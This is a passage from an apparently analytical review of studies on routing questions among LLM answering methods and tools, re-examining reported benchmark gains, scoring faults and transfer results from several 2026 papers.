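Most of the gains described so far came from tests on one kind of question at a time, but a real system receives a mix. It could benefit from using the right tool for each question, or lose those gains by choosing the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues, whose learned router appeared in earlier sections, ran the broadest test of whether the gains hold on mixed questions. Their results favour routing, but by less than they report.

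### Six ways of answering ten benchmarks

They tried six ways of answering with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B:

- Direct: the model answers in one go.
- Step by step: the prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning first.
- Tool loop: the model alternates reasoning with web searches and Python, for up to 15 turns.
- Plan first: the model writes a plan and then carries it out with the same tools.
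- Self-review: the model answers with tools, criticises its answer and revises it, up to three times.
- Recursive code: the model writes a program with gaps in it, then fills the gaps with more code. It can also search the web.

The table gives GPT-5's scores in percent. The last row weights every task equally.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Direct | Step by step | Tool loop | Plan first | Self-review | Recursive code |
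|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 100 | 85 | 70 | 86 | 35 | 85 | 95 |
| MATH-500 | 100 | 86 | 84 | 80 | 75 | 69 | 86 |
| AIME | 60 | 90 | 87 | 87 | 90 | 75 | 88 |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 62 | 58 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 61 |
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 100 | 37 | 26 | 27 | 27 | 29 | 35 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 100 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 83 | 85 | 84 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50 | 20 | 16 | 26 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
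| GAIA (research with web and files) | 50 | 28 | 40 | 72 | 68 | 58 | 38 |
| SEAL (recent events) | 50 | 16 | 34 | 28 | 48 | 46 | 10 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 51 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 761 | 58.7 | 56.4 | 61.8 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 59.4 |

Step-by-step prompting cut GPT-5's HumanEval score from 85 to 70. The tool loop helped it most on GAIA. One GAIA question asks for the first name of the character in the Polish series *Magda M.* portrayed by the actor who played Ray in the Polish version of *Everybody Loves Raymond*. Without tools, GPT-5 answered Andrzej or Bartek. After seven searches, some in Polish, it found the right answer, Wojciech.

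Over all 761 tasks, the tool loop solved 23 more than direct answering, and 22 of those came from GAIA. On the other nine benchmarks its gains and losses almost cancelled out, so its lead depends heavily on the share of GAIA questions in the mixture. When Zhou and colleagues gave each benchmark equal weight, so that the 50 GAIA tasks counted as much as the 100 from MMLU, the lead rose from 3.0 points to 5.3.

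If GPT-5 had used the best of the six ways on each benchmark, it would have scored 66.9 percent, about five points more than the tool loop. This figure is a little too high because the best ways were chosen from the same results used to calculate the score. The oracle scored 74.1 percent. Gaining those last seven points would require distinguishing between questions within the same benchmark, and some of the gap is probably luck.

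### How much of the gap the router closed

Zhou and colleagues trained their router on 70 percent of the tasks and tested it on the other 229. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved. For the router, it shows the version that did best on average. "Model chooses" means the model read the task and picked one of the six ways itself, with no training.

| Model | Direct | Best fixed way | Learned router | Model chooses | Oracle |
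|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 60.3 or 67.1 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.8 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 42.4 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 24.9 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 27.5 | 56.8 |
| Average | 47.6 | 50.3 | 53.1 | 46.7 or 48.4 | 68.9 |

For GPT-5, the router's lead over the best fixed method is 1.8 points, or four questions. If the two gave different results on only 16 of the 229 questions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about four. For Qwen3-30B, the router had no lead. The average lead of 2.8 points comes from Gemini and Qwen3-Max.

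Zhou and colleagues report that the router recovers 31 percent of the oracle gap for GPT-5, measured from direct answering and calculated as (64.2 − 60.3) / (72.9 − 60.3). This is a fair measure of the benefit to someone who now answers everything directly. But anyone can switch to the best fixed method without building a router, so the router's own contribution should be measured from that method's score. On that basis, it recovers 1.8 / 10.5, or about 17 percent. The average over the four models falls from 26 to 15 percent.

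The saving in tokens is more convincing. With GPT-5, the router used about 7,000 tokens per task, compared with 14,000 for always using the tool loop and 3,500 for always answering directly. It used fewer tokens than the tool loop because it answered most tasks directly, and its accuracy was roughly the same, or perhaps slightly higher.

### GPT-5's own choices

The paper's text gives GPT-5 a score of 67.1 percent when it chose its own route, but the results table gives 60.3 percent. If the higher figure is right, GPT-5 beat the learned router by about six questions, which contradicts the paper's statement that self-routing always trailed the router. The lower figure is the same as GPT-5's score for answering directly, which would mean self-routing brought no improvement.

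According to a caption elsewhere in the paper, GPT-5 chose the direct way for every task, which would produce a score of 60.3, but another table shows it choosing the direct way for 65 percent of tasks. Most likely the experiment was run twice, and the results table still holds the earlier run. If so, the strongest of the four models didn't need a separate router. But six questions is a small margin, and an error like this makes the figure hard to rely on.

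The weaker models chose worse than the router, but the paper overstates how badly. It describes both Qwen models as falling well below direct answering. Qwen3-Max scored 7.4 points below it, but Qwen3-30B scored 2.6 points above it and 5.3 points below its own best fixed method.

All these choices happen before the model starts work, but *Chain of Mindset* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026) lets a controlling model switch methods partway through a problem. After each result, it can call for a diagram, a stretch of focused reasoning, several approaches in parallel, or Python. Across six benchmarks, this beat the strongest alternative by nearly 5 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models.

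In one of their examples, the system had to work out how long the Sun's arms would be if the Sun were the head of a body. It drew a figure, estimated that an arm is 3.5 times the size of a head, took "size" to mean the Sun's radius, and had Python multiply 3.5 by 696,340 to get 2,437,190 kilometres. Python did only the easiest step. The step that mattered was the choice of radius, which the system made in text, since using the diameter would have doubled the answer.

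### Scores that look like faults

Some results in the Select-then-Solve tables are too low to reflect what the models can do. Gemini solved 2 of 60 AIME problems and 12 of 100 MATH-500 problems with the tool loop, but 24 and 82 when answering directly. GPT-5 solved 52 and 80 with the same loop, so the loop works. The software probably mishandled Gemini's calls or misread its answers.

There are other cases:

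- Qwen3-Max with self-review got 10 percent on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25.
- Qwen3-Max with recursive code solved one AIME problem in 60, against 35 when it answered directly.
- Qwen3-30B got 18 percent on HumanEval when it answered directly and 96 percent with recursive code.
- On SEAL, which asks about recent events, step-by-step prompting without any search did as well as or better than every way with tools for three of the four models. It took Gemini from 22 to 62 percent. Reasoning can't supply news, but the scoring program compares the words in an answer with the words in the correct one, and a longer answer has more chances to match.

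These faults favor the router, because it can learn to avoid a method that is broken for one kind of question, while the best fixed method still loses points there. Gemini had the largest router gain. If its tool loop had only matched direct answering on the two mathematics benchmarks, it would have solved 61.1 percent of the 761 tasks, about five points more than Gemini's best fixed method and about the same as the learned router's 61.0 percent on the test tasks. Repairing that one fault might therefore have improved results as much as the router did.

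Real systems have faults too, and a router that avoids them is useful, but an engineer who saw a result of 2 out of 60 would fix the loop rather than route around it.

The same faults enlarge the oracle gap, because the oracle can always avoid a broken method. The gaps in the paper's table range from 12.4 points for GPT-5 to 24.1 for Qwen3-30B. They average 19.3, not the 17.1 that Zhou and colleagues report. I would not treat either average as the gain available to a system whose methods all work.

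### Questions of a kind the router has not seen

Zhou and colleagues trained and tested their router on the same ten benchmarks, so its scores don't show how it would handle other questions.

Some routers can't be tested for whether their gains hold across mixed benchmarks, because they rely on knowing which benchmark a question came from. *Chain of Simulation* (Sheikhi, 2026) used keyword rules to choose among three ways of prompting four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. One rule applies whenever a question is labeled "StrategyQA", the name of one of the three test sets. The rules sent 88 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems to the method meant for calculation, which solved 81 percent of them. The other 12 percent went to other methods, and none were solved correctly. The overall score was 71.5 percent, one point above the best method without routing, on a sample of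 50 problems per model.

Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) ran a proper test of transfer in *Atlas*. Their system, ATLAS, has two routers. It picks one of five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one of four tools: Python, web search, a calculator, or a scoring model that compares five attempts at a problem and keeps the best.

The cluster router does no training in the usual sense. It computes an embedding of each example question and sorts the examples into eight clusters of similar questions. For every cluster, it records how often each pair succeeded and what it cost. A new question goes to the nearest cluster, and the router picks the pair with the highest value of

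*U* = (1 − *α*) × accuracy − *α* × cost,

with *α* set to 0.5. To take invented numbers, a pair with 90 percent accuracy and a cost of 0.20 gets 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, and a pair with 80 percent accuracy and a cost of 0.05 gets 0.40 − 0.025 = 0.375, so the cheaper pair wins.

The other router is Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning. It reasons about the question, calls a pair, reads the result and can call another, for up to four turns. It earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for breaking the required format, and loses 0.15 for calling a model other than the one labelled best for that question.

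To test transfer, Wu and colleagues gave both routers examples from only three of the ten benchmarks, which cover arithmetic, factual questions and simple programs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with GPT-5 answering by itself in the last column.

| Test set | Cluster router, examples from all ten | Cluster router, examples from three | Trained router, examples from three | GPT-5 alone |
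|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three example sets (average) | 70.2 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 91.5 | 91.5 | 85.4 | 93.4 |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 53.6 | 51.4 | 52.2 | 61.5 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 66.8 | 45.6 | 62.7 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 46.4 | 29.0 | 42.0 | 85.7 |
| AMC (contest mathematics) | 82.5 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 97.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 13.3 | 43.3 | 93.3 |
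| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 3.3 | 33.3 | 94.6 |
| All ten | 63.5 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 85.0 |

The cluster router handled unfamiliar benchmarks well when it had seen similar questions before. It had seen other programming and factual questions, so its score did not drop on HumanEval and dropped only a little on WebQuestions. Its scores fell sharply on logic, science and contest mathematics. The router must assign every problem to a cluster, and the nearest one for contest problems was presumably arithmetic, which uses a calculator and a model unsuited to them. Its average score on the seven unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 60.6 to 40.2 percent. The fall in its overall average, to 49.2 percent, was smaller because that average includes the three familiar benchmarks.

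The trained router averaged 55.2 percent on the same seven. Wu and colleagues conclude that it learned general principles about which tool suits which problem. But it may mostly have learned to follow its prompt, which describes the available models and tools and includes advice such as that Llama-3.1-8B is best for common-sense and factual questions. The advice isn't enough by itself, since the router scored 36.4 percent before training, but the researchers didn't test the trained router without the descriptions. When they added two models and another scoring tool without retraining, the average rose from 59.4 to 61.7 percent.

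Neither router varies its choices much within a benchmark. On nine of the ten sets, the trained router sent more than 90 percent of the questions to the same pair. For AIME, it always paired a model trained for reasoning with the five-attempt scorer. Its gain there combines the effects of a better model, more attempts and a tool, which the study doesn't separate.

GPT-5 alone beat both routers on every row. The cluster router edged ahead on only one of the ten sets, the arithmetic one, with 83.3 percent against 82.9. The result is a good argument for routing if only small models are available, but it gives little reason to route for anyone who can afford GPT-5, which is more than a year old.

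### Remembered questions and new ones

BoundaryRouter makes a simpler choice, between answering at once with GPT-4o and handing the question to an agent that searches the web and takes minutes. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, designed it to work from the first day, before anyone knows which answers are right. They ran both systems on 87 questions, 57 from MMLU and 30 from GAIA, and stored each question with the two answers and the time each took. For a new question, the software finds the most similar stored ones, and a language model compares their answers using a fixed checklist and chooses which system to use.

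It was tested on the 87 stored questions, on reworded copies of them, and on 87 new questions labelled out-of-domain. The new questions also come from MMLU and GAIA, so "new topics" would be a better description. The table gives the number of right answers out of 87, with the average time per question in brackets. I added the last row for comparison, using a rule that sends every MMLU question to GPT-4o and every GAIA question to the agent.

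| System | Stored questions | Reworded | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o directly | 46 (4 s) | 47 (2 s) | 56 (5 s) |
| Agent | 67 (265 s) | 69 (170 s) | 76 (232 s) |
| BoundaryRouter | 62 (102 s) | 62 (93 s) | 67 (92 s) |
| Fixed rule by benchmark | 59 (152 s) | 61 (97 s) | 69 (138 s) |

BoundaryRouter took about 60 percent less time than the agent but always scored lower. On questions already stored in its memory, it was more accurate and faster than the fixed rule. On reworded questions, the two were almost equal. On new questions, the fixed rule got two more right but took about 50 percent longer.

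The memory also helped less on new questions than the paper suggests. The researchers scored each router from 0 to 1 on how well its choices matched the better system. On new questions, GPT-5 scored 0.26 without the memory, when it had only a short description of the two systems, and 0.61 with the full method. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.58 to 0.54, and Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at 0.56. Yet Wang and colleagues write that their method had the highest score on new questions for all three.

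The gap between the two systems reflects a difference in models as well as tools, because the agent reasons with Claude Sonnet 4 and the direct answers come from GPT-4o.

### Which tasks gain from tools

A mixed benchmark gives one overall gain, which depends on the mixture. It is more useful to know the gain for each kind of task. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE-Bench*, tested eight models with and without tools on six sets of about 500 questions. Averaged over the models, the tools changed accuracy by:

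- +25.9 points on SimpleQA, which asks for single obscure facts
- +4.1 on HotpotQA
- −0.6 on Omni-MATH, which has olympiad problems
- −2.4 on MATH
- −3.3 on GSM8K
- −7.4 on SQuAD v2, where a model has to notice when a question has no answer

Search helped most when one page held the answer. It helped less on HotpotQA, where the model still had to combine what it found. On SQuAD v2, the retrieved passages probably led models to answer questions they should have declined. Search-R1, which was trained to search, shows both the benefit and the harm most strongly. With tools, its score rose from 8.0 to 70.8 percent on SimpleQA and fell from 54.6 to 22.0 percent on SQuAD v2.

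The models did slightly worse at mathematics with tools, even though they could write up to 4,096 tokens with them (3,072 for Qwen3-8B) and only 2,048 without. This difference in limits makes the results worse for tools than they look. Several models already scored above 90 percent on GSM8K and MATH, so Python had little left to correct, but scores on Omni-MATH had plenty of room to improve. Li and colleagues think that code helps only if the model first turns the problem into the right program, which fits the evidence on arithmetic and logic.

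For the larger question sets, they kept only the 500 questions on which Qwen3-4B had scored worst without tools, to exclude questions that don't need a tool. They measured those scores by word matching but graded the main test with a language model as judge. On the questions chosen from SQuAD v2, Qwen3-4B scored zero by word matching and 70.2 percent by the judge, so many of the "hardest" questions were ones it had answered acceptably in different words. The largest gain was on SimpleQA, whose questions were not selected this way, so it avoids this problem.

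The benchmark has two further tasks that require tools. GPT-5.4 did best at designing small experiments, as a general ranking of models would have predicted, scoring 4.8 out of 5. But Qwen3-32B did best at handling customers of an online shop, scoring 4.5 against 3.6 for GPT-5.4.

### Whether stronger models gain less

If a tool corrects a share *r* of the answers that a model would get wrong, and spoils a share *h* of those it would get right, then a model with unaided accuracy *p* gains

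(1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *h*.

Suppose a tool corrects 50 percent of the answers a model would get wrong and spoils 5 percent of those it would get right. A model that gets 30 percent right unaided gains 33.5 percentage points. One that gets 90 percent right gains half a point, and above about 91 percent the tool lowers accuracy. Tools that supply a skill should therefore help less as models acquire that skill, while tools that supply missing information should remain useful, as search did for facts that changed after training.

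Zhou and colleagues' four models fit this, although not in the way they describe. The table gives scores in percent, and the last column shows the best score among the five other methods.

| Model | GAIA, direct | GAIA, tool loop | MATH-500, direct | MATH-500, best other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 28 | 42 | 34 |
| Qwen3-Max | 18 | 56 | 56 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 70 | 82 | 80 |
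| GPT-5 | 28 | 72 | 86 | 86 |

On GAIA, where the model has to look things up, the strongest model gained the most (44 points) and the weakest gained the least (16). Searching takes skill, and a weak model may choose poor queries or misread the pages it finds, which means a low *r* in the formula.

In Zhou and colleagues' table, no alternative beat direct answering on MATH-500 for any of the models. However, they write that the best alternative led by 23 points for Qwen3-30B and that this lead disappeared for GPT-5.

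Their best example of a weak model gaining from structure is HumanEval, where step-by-step prompting raised Qwen3-30B's score from 18 to 64 percent and lowered GPT-5's. But Qwen3-30B evidently already had the skill, since it wrote 96 of the 100 programs correctly with recursive code, one more than GPT-5's best. The prompt for direct answers asks for the final answer in a box, a notation meant for mathematics, so most of Qwen3-30B's failures with that prompt were probably programs that the scoring software couldn't extract.

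In TIDE-Bench, the gains on single facts seem to vanish as models improve.

| Model | Tool calls per question, all six sets | SimpleQA, no tools (%) | SimpleQA, tools (%) | Omni-MATH, no tools (%) | Omni-MATH, tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 5.8 | 45.0 | 34.8 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.03 | 42.4 | 73.2 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 51.0 | 60.6 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.01 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 68.4 | 60.0 |

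The gain on SimpleQA falls from 39 points to 31, then 10, then −6, even though the newer models still didn't know many of the facts. GPT-5.4 got more than half of the questions wrong without tools, so search could have helped a great deal. But it hardly searched, making about 36 calls in 3,000 questions, so its results with tools barely measure the effect of tools.

Python can't explain the 8.4 points GPT-5.4 lost on Omni-MATH either, since the model almost never ran any. The prompt is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues had every model request tools by typing special tags, so that models without built-in tool calling could take part. GPT-5.4 has built-in tool calling and may have ignored the tags. GPT-4o, an older model that used the tags about once per question, got the highest score on SimpleQA, which suggests that GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 would have done better if they had searched more.

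When a model lacks the skill to solve a problem, a stronger model is often the only remedy. The answer to one Humanity's Last Exam question, a product of eight numbers from knot theory, is 2,490,840,000. GPT-5 answered 362,880 in all six ways it tried the question, because it made the same plausible guess about the pattern each time. In the tool loop, it used all 15 of its tool calls looking for a paper that would settle the question and found nothing. The six attempts used about 295,000 tokens.
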